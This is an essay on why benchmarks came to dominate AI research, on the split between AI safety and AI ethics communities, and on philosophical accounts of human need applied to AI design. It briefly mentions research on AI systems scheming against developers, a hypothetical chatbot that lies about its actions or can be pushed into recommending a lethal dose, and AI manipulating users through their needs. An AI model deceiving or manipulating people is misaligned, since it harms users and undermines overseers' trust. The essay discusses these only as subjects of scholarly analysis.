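*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews with 45 people and the popularity of different methods across 90,000 papers to explain why benchmarks became so important. Koch and Peterson argue that in the first decades of AI research, researchers had no agreed way to tell whether they were making progress. The field's leaders disagreed about what "artificial intelligence" meant and split into rival schools. The main funder was DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, whose managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to an official history, they relied partly on speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

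In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed a competition in which researchers would build programs for a fixed task and the agency would score them on data the researchers hadn't seen. The winner would get the grant, but everyone would have to share their methods. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system built on hand-written rules. It won decisively the next year against a larger field. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the two rounds of scoring largely settled a debate that had gone on for years.

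Koch and Peterson distinguish organic evaluation, in which researchers gradually reach a consensus by weighing many qualities, from formal evaluation, which scores work on one or a few. Organic evaluation might favor a theory because it is accurate, simple, original and easy to explain, whereas a benchmark measures only accuracy. They call the result of formal evaluation an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop and gets large harvests but loses variety. After 2012, publications on neural networks rose sharply while those on other methods stayed flat and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* explains how benchmarking and the growth of neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks favored large neural networks because they were very accurate, and the networks were so hard to understand that researchers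 had little besides scores to judge them by.

This history also suggests that benchmarks alone don't create a monoculture. For 25 years after the first contest, several families of methods remained competitive, and reviewers still rewarded qualities other than benchmark accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from little data. Tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced it. The field narrowed once researchers discovered that neural networks kept improving with more data and computing power, most of which belonged to a few companies. The monoculture therefore consists of one standard and one method, and the standard could outlast the method, because researchers would have strong reason to switch if something else started beating neural networks on benchmarks.

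Machine learning researchers often get a large network to work much as Knorr Cetina's molecular biologists got their experiments to work, by varying it and keeping whatever helps, without finding out why. In 2017 Recht and Ali Rahimi compared this to alchemy in an award acceptance speech. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that rejecting methods because nobody has a theory of them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when they fell somewhere else. Unlike the biologists, machine learning researchers have public leaderboards that show whose variation worked best.

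### What benchmarks are good for, and what they miss

A benchmark can quickly settle a question that peer reviewers might argue about for months. Everyone uses the same data, so a lab can't easily explain away a rival's better score. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and thinks it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds. Benchmarks fit Longino's condition that no view should win merely because its supporters are powerful, since a good score counts whoever gets it, but they fit it less well now that a competitive score can require more computing power than any university owns.

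Benchmarks have also worked better than theory gave reason to expect. Statisticians advise restricting access to test data, but machine-learning researchers publish theirs online for anyone to use. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". The stable rankings on the new ImageNet photographs are some of the best evidence that benchmarks worked.

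Recent critics disagree about how much is wrong with benchmarking. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, attack the habit of filling computational linguistics papers with score tables, which they consider irrelevant to knowledge and bad for the environment and social equality. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, links benchmarks to the demand for ever larger datasets, and that demand to breaches of privacy and copyright and harm to underpaid data workers. Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) say that benchmarking wasn't a mistake, but ask what a field loses by concentrating its evaluation on benchmarks.

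*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticizes benchmark scores most directly. It argues that which model wins often depends more on the choice of test than on the method, a problem known as the benchmark lottery. Random differences between training runs can also be larger than the improvement a paper reports. This is consistent with the stable rankings on ImageNet, because a new set of photographs could overturn a lead of 0.2 percentage points but not one of 11. In the Fragile Families Challenge, where the best submissions had similar scores, resampling the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time. A large jump on a leaderboard is therefore much more trustworthy than a new first place alone.

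The paper proposes that researchers judge work by its ideas and design experiments to test each one. This would help when a score improves and nobody knows why. However, someone would then have to decide which ideas are good, and AI researchers could not agree on that before benchmarks existed. A more modest change would be to keep the benchmarks but ask researchers to report the variation between training runs in every paper, so that readers can see whether a lead could be due to chance.

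### AI safety and its own institutions

Many AI safety researchers worry most about future systems that people could no longer control. Nobody can test such a system yet, so part of the field has developed other ways to persuade. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that formed around three sets of ideas: effective altruism, the attempt to work out how to do the most good with limited resources; longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly; and the study of existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

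Ahmed and colleagues examine four sites where this community produces and spreads its knowledge:

- **Web forums and career advice.** They imagine a computer science student who reads about the dangers of AI in a student group, follows the debates on a forum, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety research on the same forum. The community that recruited her also publishes the work she learns from.
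- **Forecasting.** Forecasters estimate, for example, when AI will match human abilities. No record of past cases exists against which to check a forecast of human extinction, so readers have to judge the reasoning, or the forecaster's success with other questions.
- **Research papers.** Many appear first on a forum, a company website or a preprint server, where authors post work before peer review.
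- **Prize competitions.** In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own probability estimates about advanced AI. A successful entry had to change the judges' minds. The fund closed later that year, after his company went bankrupt.

Ahmed and colleagues say that this culture "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that people need to understand it to evaluate those claims. But a moral motive for asking a question doesn't make the answer wrong. Cancer researchers want to save lives, and people don't generally trust their trials less because of it. The motive is a problem if it leads researchers to accept weaker evidence for the answer they expected, which outsiders are often the first to notice.

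*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that the field doesn't hear from enough outsiders. AI safety researchers often share friends, homes and funders in a few cities. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to this work ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods. One paper warns that research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers could repeat the errors of ape language research fifty years ago, when confirmation bias misled well-meaning scientists.

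AI safety researchers have several reasons for publishing outside the usual venues. Academics dismissed their concerns as fringe for years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them. Companies own the strongest models, and outsiders usually can't examine how those models work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reports that safety researchers outside universities give three other reasons: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to write them.

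Speed and access are good reasons to work outside a university but much weaker reasons to avoid outside critics, since a researcher can email a sceptic without waiting for a journal. The first of Krueger's three reasons practically confirms the charge, because people who talk only to their collaborators will rarely hear an objection their collaborators haven't thought of. The field does well on Longino's condition that there be places for criticism. Transformer praises the quick, detailed and good-faith discussion on LessWrong, the forum many alignment researchers use, and calls it rare in traditional venues. The field does worse on Longino's condition of equal authority. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, a newcomer must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

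These descriptions don't fit everyone who works on AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 1,780 safety papers by the remedies they propose, and the largest group concerned robustness, such as keeping a system reliable when its inputs change or someone attacks it. A researcher can work on robustness, and demonstrate the results with a benchmark, without having any view about extinction. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the view that it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would seem to include a study of racist hiring software. They find this view appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk.

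### AI ethics and harms that have already happened

AI ethics researchers usually start from harms that systems are causing now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They write that safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions and past injustices behind the data. Ethics researchers typically ask who gets hurt, who is responsible and whose values the system serves.

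In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru relied on test scores as much as any engineer, but their result was a difference in scores between groups rather than an average over everybody. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The average score on an ordinary benchmark could easily hide this difference. If darker-skinned women made up one in twenty of the test photographs, and the error rate for everyone else was 0.8%, the average error would be only about 2.5%.

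Ethics researchers also use evidence other than scores. They interview people whom a system affects, involve them in its design, and examine where its data came from and who labelled it. They have applied this approach to benchmarks too. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) examines the history of competitive testing and argues that the datasets behind it are often built through arbitrary processes and don't fully represent the tasks they are supposed to measure.

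Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep the camps apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about catastrophe takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers and engineers say that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system. The first complaint is partly about evidence, because harm that has happened is much easier to document than harm that hasn't. Ethics researchers can fairly ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as whether existing models deceive their users, but not for documented cases of the catastrophe that safety researchers are trying to prevent.

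### Counting who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. Each paper's score is

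score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches).

A paper with a score of 1 counts as purely safety, one with a score of 0 counts as purely ethics, and anything in between counts as mixed. The two camps made up 45% and 46% of papers, and under 10% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller combined the scores of each author's papers in the same way, then drew a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of ties connect people in the same camp.

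To test whether chance could produce such a figure, they used two null models, which are artificial versions of the network without the pattern under investigation. One shuffles the labels among the authors without changing the ties, and the other rewires the ties at random while preserving each author's label and number of co-authors. The real figure was well outside the range produced by 1,000 runs of each model. With shuffled labels, only about half of the ties would be within a camp.

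The labels are a weak point. "Explainability" and "validation" count as safety words, and "transparency" and "copyright" as ethics words, so a paper can easily be misclassified. More awkwardly, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network are labelled mixed, which is surprisingly high for a field split into two camps. However, it is easy to be labelled mixed, since an author with twenty safety papers gets the label if one of them mentions transparency.

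It also isn't clear how mixed authors fit into the headline figure. Roytburg and Miller say that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, because any paper shared by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would give at least one of them a keyword from the other side. If the network contained only pure authors, every collaboration would be within a camp. Their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) also add up only if every collaboration involves just two groups, with about 47 in every 100 between safety authors, 36 between ethics authors and 17 across the two. They must have put each mixed author into one camp or the other, but they don't say how.

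This matters because a shared paper counts towards both authors' labels. Suppose two co-authors have each written three papers, including one together, and a coin toss labels each paper safety or ethics. If each author's camp is the label on most of their papers, the two will land in the same camp 62.5% of the time. Both null models remove this effect, so they make the divide look larger than it is. The real figure of 83.1% is also well above 62.5%, and there probably is a divide. But a fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

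Their other results are weaker than they appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. The figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence would exist in any network of the same shape. They also found that a chain of five co-authorships can connect 23.6% of pairs of authors within safety and 16.9% of pairs across the divide, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are on average slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

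### Comparing what they write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with that of 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took those papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used software to compare the vocabulary, and one of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy.

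Ethics papers dealt far more with discrimination, working conditions and people's ability to appeal against automated decisions, while safety papers dealt more with adversarial attacks, unfamiliar inputs and systems that pursue the wrong goal. But researchers in both fields worried about unreliable benchmarks, opaque models, misuse and weak regulation, and tried to teach AI systems human values. The language of the abstracts has also grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike.

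Both camps want to explain how a model reaches its decisions, but for different purposes. Ethics researchers mainly want explanations for people seeking to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers mainly want them for engineers trying to prevent one. An explanation that is useful to a refused loan applicant may not help an engineer find a hidden fault in the network. If the two camps agreed that "interpretability matters", their agreement could be partly verbal, like the health service team's agreement on "need".

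Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people deal with the tension between the camps. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks and puts off newcomers. In disengagement, people avoid the subject and focus on their technical work, which avoids conflict but leaves caricatures of the other side uncorrected. In compartmentalized coexistence, a conference might hold one panel on fairness and another on alignment, so discussion stays polite but nobody has to answer hard questions. In critical bridging, people state where they disagree and work together on shared problems, for example by designing an evaluation jointly.

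They favour the fourth and recommend starting with shared problems before trying to reconcile communities or worldviews. Their map shows where such problems might be found, but not whether bridging produces better research than coexistence, which can work well when two problems have little to do with each other. They also accept that confrontation may be useful where a compromise would weaken regulation.

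### Separate authors or separate standards

Neither study measures what the two camps accept as evidence. Cardiologists and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but both trust a good randomised trial. Safety and ethics researchers may likewise seldom collaborate because they study different topics, attend different conferences and have different funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also chose their papers largely by publication venue, so their comparison can't separate the effect of venue from that of field.

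Their best clue to a difference in standards is that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do. Even this difference could come from what each group studies. Safety researchers can't interview people harmed by a system that doesn't exist, and affected people, such as patients, can say little about a mathematical fault in a training procedure. The absence of affected people would be harder to explain in safety research on chatbots, which already have many users.

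Roytburg and Miller say that AI safety and AI ethics share almost no empirical standards, because safety researchers attack a system to find its worst failures and ethics researchers audit it for bias. But fields that run different tests can still share standards. Suppose the health service tries out a chatbot that answers patients' questions. It gives bad advice in 1% of conversations overall and in 4% of conversations with people who write poor English, and a determined user can get it to recommend a lethal dose. An engineer may care most about the first finding, an ethics researcher about the second and a safety researcher about the third, but they can all accept all three findings.

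AI research communities would have different standards if one rejected a finding that another accepted. Suppose five patients say in interviews that a chatbot humiliated them, and a safety tester has one transcript in which it lied about what it had done. An engineer used to averages may dismiss both as anecdotes. Ethics and safety researchers are used to treating a few cases as proof that something can happen, so they might agree with each other more than with the engineer. Testing this would mean showing researchers from all three fields the same evidence and asking what they conclude. A 2026 survey in which safety and ethics researchers were questioned directly is closer to such a test than any count of co-authors.

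## Why fields disagree about what a need is

The health service team could agree to fill its 500 places "by need" partly because the phrase leaves out what the extra care is for. A complete statement of need has the form "A needs X for purpose P". Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, and an arsonist needs a match to start a fire. Both statements can be true, but only the first gives anyone a reason to help.

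The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a long dispute about the third part. Brian Barry argued in 1965 that needs have no moral weight of their own, because a need matters only as much as its purpose. On his view, the team should stop discussing need and ask whether it wants to prevent hospital admissions, lengthen lives or relieve loneliness. David Wiggins thinks that some needs have their purpose built in. If someone says that a baby needs a clean nappy, it would be bizarre to ask what for. Wiggins calls these needs categorical and ties them to harm. In simplified form:

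A needs X if, as things stand, A can't avoid harm without X.

The two positions are closer than they look. Barry could write "to avoid harm" in place of P, and he admitted that in core cases everyone knows roughly which purposes are meant. Wiggins's shorter version works well when people agree about what harms someone, but the four specialists disagree about that, so they would do better to state the purpose every time.

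Wiggins's condition is also too strict for much of what the service does. Suppose 40% of patients like the 81-year-old woman go into hospital within a year without nurse visits, and 10% do with them. Most of these patients would have stayed out of hospital anyway, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) finds Wiggins's account inadequate and offers counterfactual and probabilistic ones. Roughly, a person needs something if the quality of her life, or its expected quality, depends on it in a certain way. Nurse visits that greatly reduce a patient's risk of admission could then meet a need even if she would have stayed out of hospital without them.

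### Needs, wants and satisfiers

A want or desire is a state of mind, and a need usually isn't. A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it, but she can't want it until she has. A preference is a ranking, so someone can prefer tea to coffee without needing either. People can also trade preferences against each other more freely than needs. Higher pay may make up for a dull job, but a bigger flat doesn't make up for a lack of clean water.

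The word "need" often also covers wants. Gasper's handbook entry *Needs* separates three uses. A need may be a drive or strong want, which helps explain what people do. It may be a requirement for some objective, good or bad. Or it may be a requirement for an objective that people have endorsed as a priority, and only this kind of need gives others a strong reason to act. A smoker's craving is a need in the first sense but not the third. Someone with high blood pressure needs tablets in the third sense but may feel no urge to take them. People easily slip from one use to another. For example, a company might show that people return to its chatbot every night, which is evidence of a drive, and then announce that the chatbot meets a need.

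The boundary between needs and wants is somewhat blurry. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that an unmet desire can harm a person who can't get rid of it, such as an addict. But harm is still what makes such a desire a need, and most desires can go unmet without harming the person who has them.

A satisfier is a thing or activity that meets a need in a given situation. Everyone needs nourishment, and bread, rice or a neighbour's soup can provide it. The ethnographer and the engineer have been arguing about whether the 81-year-old needs home visits, but home visits are a satisfier. She needs someone to examine her and check her tablets, and a taxi to the surgery might meet that need for less money. Gasper reports a warning about the same mistake in emergency aid, where saying that people "need relief supplies" can keep agencies from considering cash or jobs.

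The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef classified satisfiers by their side effects. Some meet several needs at once, as a nurse's phone call might catch a worsening illness and give a lonely patient company. Others meet one need at the expense of another, as the call would if it led the patient to stop ringing her sister.

Even the phrase "medical need" specifies how the need would be met. *Medical need and health need* considers whether a need is medical if medicine could address it, if medicine is the best way to address it, or only if nothing else would work. Loneliness meets the first definition, since a nurse can phone someone who is lonely, but probably not the other two.

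### Seven definitions

Human and Watkins (2022), in *Needs and artificial intelligence*, list seven definitions to illustrate how little agreement there is. In paraphrase, needs are:

- things whose absence will seriously harm a person or badly impair her life (Wiggins);
- goals that people believe everyone could share (Gough, social policy);
- real deficiencies, whether or not the person is aware of them (adult education);
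- measured differences between the present state and the desired one (educational needs assessment);
- gaps in results (Roger Kaufman, planning);
- the conditions and aspirations of full human functioning (political philosophy);
- nutriments that a living thing has to obtain to stay healthy and whole and to keep growing (Ryan and Deci, psychology).

Some of these definitions differ only in wording. Kaufman's gaps, for example, are almost the same as the measured differences. Some definitions name the thing a person lacks, others the lack itself and others the goal, but a hungry man's missing dinner, his hunger and his health are all part of one situation. The definitions disagree more seriously about which purpose counts and what evidence would show that someone has a need.

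### Harm and a place in society

Gough's definition goes back to *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), which he wrote with Len Doyal. They argue that people in every culture have two basic needs: physical health and autonomy, meaning the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Without these, a person can't take a full part in any form of life, which they regard as serious harm. They add about a dozen intermediate needs, such as protective housing, economic security and close relationships, and suggest ways to measure each. The theory is therefore open to challenge from philosophers' arguments about the basic needs and from social scientists' data on the intermediate ones.

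Soper, in an essay also titled *A Theory of Human Need*, describes a dilemma for such theories. If they include only very general goals, they will meet few objections but won't help anyone make policy. If they specify what those goals require, people from other cultures may well disagree. Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, argues that relativists have a worse problem, because they can't explain why pluralism is better than dictatorship without some universal idea of what people need. Doyal may be right about relativism, but Soper's dilemma is more pressing for the health service. Nobody on the team denies that health and autonomy matter, but they disagree about whether a weekly phone call does enough for either.

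Other philosophers define needs by a different purpose. For David Miller, needs are what a person must have to live a minimally decent life in her society, so literacy is a need in a technologically advanced country but not everywhere. By this test, internet access might become a need once patients can only book a doctor's appointment online. David Braybrooke asks what people must have to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. These roles describe a person's life as a whole better than they describe the present life of a retired woman of 81.

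### What people need to thrive

In Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness, or connection with other people. They define autonomy as acting willingly, which is different from Doyal and Gough's competence to choose. A patient may be able to choose and still feel that the nurse is pressuring her.

Psychologists test a proposed list of needs by asking people how well each need is met and how well they are doing. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues reported on 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who felt more autonomous, competent and connected tended to be doing better, whether or not they said they wanted more of these things. This is an empirical version of the philosophers' distinction between needing and wanting. However, the study can't rule out that contented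 people give more positive answers about everything.

Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory is more famous but less well supported. He arranged needs in a hierarchy (physiological needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation) and held that the lower ones dominate until people have more or less satisfied them. He allowed for exceptions and partial satisfaction. As an illustration, he made up figures for an average citizen, who might have met 85% of physiological needs and 10% of the need for self-actualisation.

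In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the existing tests of Maslow's hierarchy and found little support for it. Louis Tay and Ed Diener had much better data in 2011, from 60,865 people in 123 countries. People whose needs were met tended to be happier all over the world, and they tended to meet basic needs first. But friendship or respect contributed to people's wellbeing even when they lacked food or safety. Maslow's list of needs has therefore held up better than his ordering, and this evidence gives little support to a service that postpones companionship until it has dealt with everyone's physical needs.

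### Gaps, gains and probabilities

In needs assessment, where planners help organisations decide what to do, Kaufman defines a need as the gap between current and desired results. "Forty per cent of these patients end up in hospital, and we want it to be ten" states a need in this sense, whereas "We need three more nurses" names only a means of meeting one. The distinction is useful because managers often describe whatever they already want to buy as a need. But the size of the gap depends on who sets the target. Raising the target from 10 to 35 per cent would remove most of the need without any patient getting better.

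Economists have at least two approaches. Human and Watkins say that they routinely look at needs through income elasticity, which measures how strongly purchases respond to income:

income elasticity = % change in quantity bought / % change in income.

If a household's income rises by 10% and it buys 2% more bread, its income elasticity for bread is 0.2. A very low figure suggests a need, because people buy about as much of the thing whether they are richer or poorer. Economists can calculate this from purchases, without asking people what matters to them. But cigarettes may qualify as a need by this test, while a wheelchair ramp that a poor household can't afford may not. Gasper adds that mainstream economics has often tried to avoid the word "need" altogether. Gough (2023) wants to replace the field's usual standard of value, preference satisfaction, with one based on universal needs.

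Health economists more often define need as capacity to benefit. In a 1993 version by Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff, a patient's need is the amount of care it would take to improve her health as much as possible. A dying man whom no treatment can help therefore has no need for treatment, however ill he is. This is partly a point about satisfiers, the things that can meet a need. He may still need pain relief and company, because he could benefit from both.

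Even a shared definition of need and perfect measurements wouldn't determine who gets help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who are short of 1,000 and 500 kilocalories a day, with only 600 to share. Dividing the food in proportion to need gives them 400 and 200, which leaves them 600 and 300 short. Giving them 550 and 50 leaves both 450 short. Minimising the total shortfall favours the person whose body uses food more efficiently. The encyclopedia concludes that no principle is uniquely defensible when resources are scarce. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* examines similar complications in health care.

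Computer science contributes a way to calculate necessity. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal reasoning in AI, defined the probability of necessity as

PN = P(*Y* would not have happened without *X* | *X* and *Y* both happened).

Suppose the service assigns home visits at random. Of every 100 patients with visits, 90 stay out of hospital, and of every 100 without visits, 60 do. If visits never cause an admission, 30 of the 90 would have been admitted without them, so the probability of necessity (PN) is one third. If visiting nurses sometimes send patients to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, PN could be as high as 40/90, or 44%. For a new patient, the service would want to know the chance that she would go into hospital without visits but stay out with them, which is 30% if visits never cause an admission.

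These calculations come close to Colton's idea that a need is a kind of dependence. They measure the link between X and P but don't help anyone choose P, so an engineer could apply the same formula to the arsonist's need for a match.

### A patient who refuses dialysis

In 1972 the British social policy researcher Jonathan Bradshaw sorted needs by how people establish them. A normative need is one that an expert identifies. A felt need is what a person says she wants. An expressed need is a felt need that she has acted on, for example by joining a waiting list. A comparative need exists when a person goes without a service that similar people receive. Each of the four can be present or absent, except that an expressed need requires a felt one, which leaves 12 combinations. The cost of care mostly follows expressed need, because it covers only care that patients sought and received.

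These accounts lead to different answers in a hard case. A 74-year-old woman has kidney failure. Her doctors expect her to die within weeks without dialysis and to live about three years with it. She understands this and refuses dialysis because she doesn't want to spend three days a week attached to a machine.

| Account | Does she need dialysis? |
|---|---|
| Wiggins | Yes, if dying now would be a serious harm to her |
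| Doyal and Gough | Yes for her health, but her autonomy counts too |
| Ryan and Deci | No direct answer, though forcing her would frustrate her need for autonomy |
| Maslow | Yes, and her refusal is an exception to the usual order |
| Kaufman | Yes if the desired result is survival, no if it is a few weeks at home without a machine |
| Income elasticity | No answer for a single patient |
| Capacity to benefit | Yes: three years at a weight of 0.6 would be 1.8 QALYs |
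| Bradshaw | Normative and comparative need, but no felt or expressed need |
| Pearl | Dialysis is almost certainly necessary for survival, which may not be her purpose |

Most of the accounts allow that she needs dialysis in some sense, but it doesn't follow that the doctors should give it to her. Critics of distribution by need worry about this kind of paternalism. James Griffin gives the example of a group of scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment, although only the equipment meets a need. Insisting on the equipment would be odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a sensible policy can offer people ways to meet their needs and leave the final choice to them.

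It is therefore better to record her need and her refusal separately. If refusing made the need disappear, a patient who refused because she wrongly believed that dialysis meant living in hospital wouldn't need it either, and nobody would have a reason to correct her. If the need overrode the refusal, doctors could treat a competent adult by force. A patient who refuses dialysis will also still have other needs, such as relief from breathlessness, which she may be glad to accept.

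### One contested concept or several ideas

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested, meaning that people will keep disputing their proper use and each side has good reasons. According to Gallie, such a concept must express a favourable judgement about something complex, so people can weigh its parts differently, and its use must be able to change with circumstances. Each side must know that others dispute its use and defend it against theirs. All sides must also accept the authority of the same original example, and their competition must plausibly help to develop what was good in it.

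Need meets some of these conditions. A claim of need carries moral weight, though "need" isn't a term of praise. The concept is complex, because people can give different weight to how ill a patient is, how soon she will get worse and how much care would help. Its use also changes. People once saw central heating as a luxury and now count it as a need. Need also has clear cases, such as the one that opens *Winter is coming*, a 2023 study of how laypeople think about needs. Someone will fall dangerously ill without more firewood, and the study notes that hardly anyone would dispute such a need. But nobody tries to live up to this example as democrats might try to live up to an early democracy.

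The sides in a dispute over an essentially contested concept must argue with each other, and this is the condition that need fits worst. Human and Watkins say that scholars study needs in separate silos, and people who don't read one another's work aren't contesting anything. Much of the disagreement is therefore between different ideas that share a word, so psychologists who study drives and planners who measure gaps can both be right. Need as a priority claim is the best candidate for an essentially contested concept, because people do argue with one another about who should get care first.

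If team members merely use "need" for several things, they can split the term, as in Chalmers's subscript gambit, and record risk of admission, capacity to benefit and felt need in separate columns, without anyone having to give anything up. If the concept is essentially contested, splitting it won't end the argument, because someone must still decide which column matters most, and any choice favours one side. The team can adopt a joint definition anyway, but should treat it as a decision that people can challenge and revise.

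The service probably has to do both. It might agree, for example, that for the next twelve months a patient needs the programme if extra care would cut her risk of admission by at least 20 percentage points, or if she can't otherwise see a nurse or doctor. This definition specifies A, X and P, and patients can see what it leaves out. Someone who is only lonely doesn't qualify, and she or the ethnographer can object.

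### The call for needs-aware AI

Human and Watkins want designers to consider needs from an AI system's first plans to its final evaluation. They complain that AI researchers often promise to serve human needs without explaining what needs are or how to tell whether a system has met them. Developers tend to assume, for example, that users can tell their needs from their wants and can easily put them into words.

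They describe a continuum from needs-blind systems, which disregard needs, to needs-based ones, which make needs central. Every system that isn't needs-blind counts as needs-aware, which makes the label too easy to earn, since a company could qualify by giving needs slight attention. Their idea of a need is also very broad. It includes anything necessary for a system's wellbeing or functioning, so it covers organisations and machines. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) usefully distinguishes needs based on welfare from needs in a wider sense, such as an AI system's need for electricity. A company may need more subscribers to survive, but this gives its chatbot no moral reason to keep a tired user talking.

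They don't think a single universal definition is necessary, or perhaps even desirable. They prefer working definitions for particular uses, so an AI system in health care might use one and a system in criminal justice another. Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, put more emphasis on a shared understanding across disciplines. They also call the definition of needs as gaps more "robust" than the idea that needs are whatever people say they are. The gap definition belongs to the needs-assessment tradition in which Watkins has worked, and other fields may not agree with it. But in an earlier version of the longer article, Human and Watkins explain that needs can be measured without turning them into numbers, which makes it easier for an ethnographer to join in. Human had also helped design OPENEED, a scheme for representing needs as data.

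Their claim that fields study needs in silos is plausible, but they give examples and no measurements. They say that philosophers debate needs in isolation from public health, and that computer scientists are cut off from social workers. Wiggins began *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2006) by remarking that conferences on need are "lamentably rare". But Doyal and Gough deliberately combined philosophy with social science, and Gasper draws on economics, psychology and philosophy. Counting who cites whom would test the claim better.

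Human and Watkins say that working across silos also means working across "epistemological divides", citing Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* in passing. They don't argue that different ways of making knowledge lead to different definitions of need. The idea has some merit, since fields do tend to define need by what they can observe: psychologists by answers to questionnaires, economists by purchases or health gained, and planners by results. But Barry, Wiggins, Braybrooke and Miller all work by philosophical argument and still disagree. What people want to use the word for probably matters at least as much. A psychologist who wants to explain why some people thrive and a manager who has one place left to give would want different definitions even if they had trained together.

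Watkins and Human raise a more serious danger, that whoever defines needs gains power, often without anyone noticing. They compare an AI system that offers a patient options for care with one that determines what she needs. The second has much more power, because calling something a need suggests that there is no alternative. Human and Watkins add that a system with information about people's needs could manipulate them, for example by meeting a need only if they do something in return. Working definitions don't remove this danger, and could increase it if each company writes its own. Braybrooke would include the people in need among those who decide what counts as a need, as would Doyal and Gough. For the health service, this would mean inviting some patients to take part in that decision before the engineer trains anything.

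### Needs in newer AI research

More recent work on AI and needs hasn't settled on one definition. *Toward Needs-Conscious Design* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2025) takes its idea of need from Nonviolent Communication, a method for resolving conflicts. People who use the method describe what happened without judging it, name their feelings, trace these to unmet needs and make a request. For example, someone who feels betrayed may discover a need for trust.

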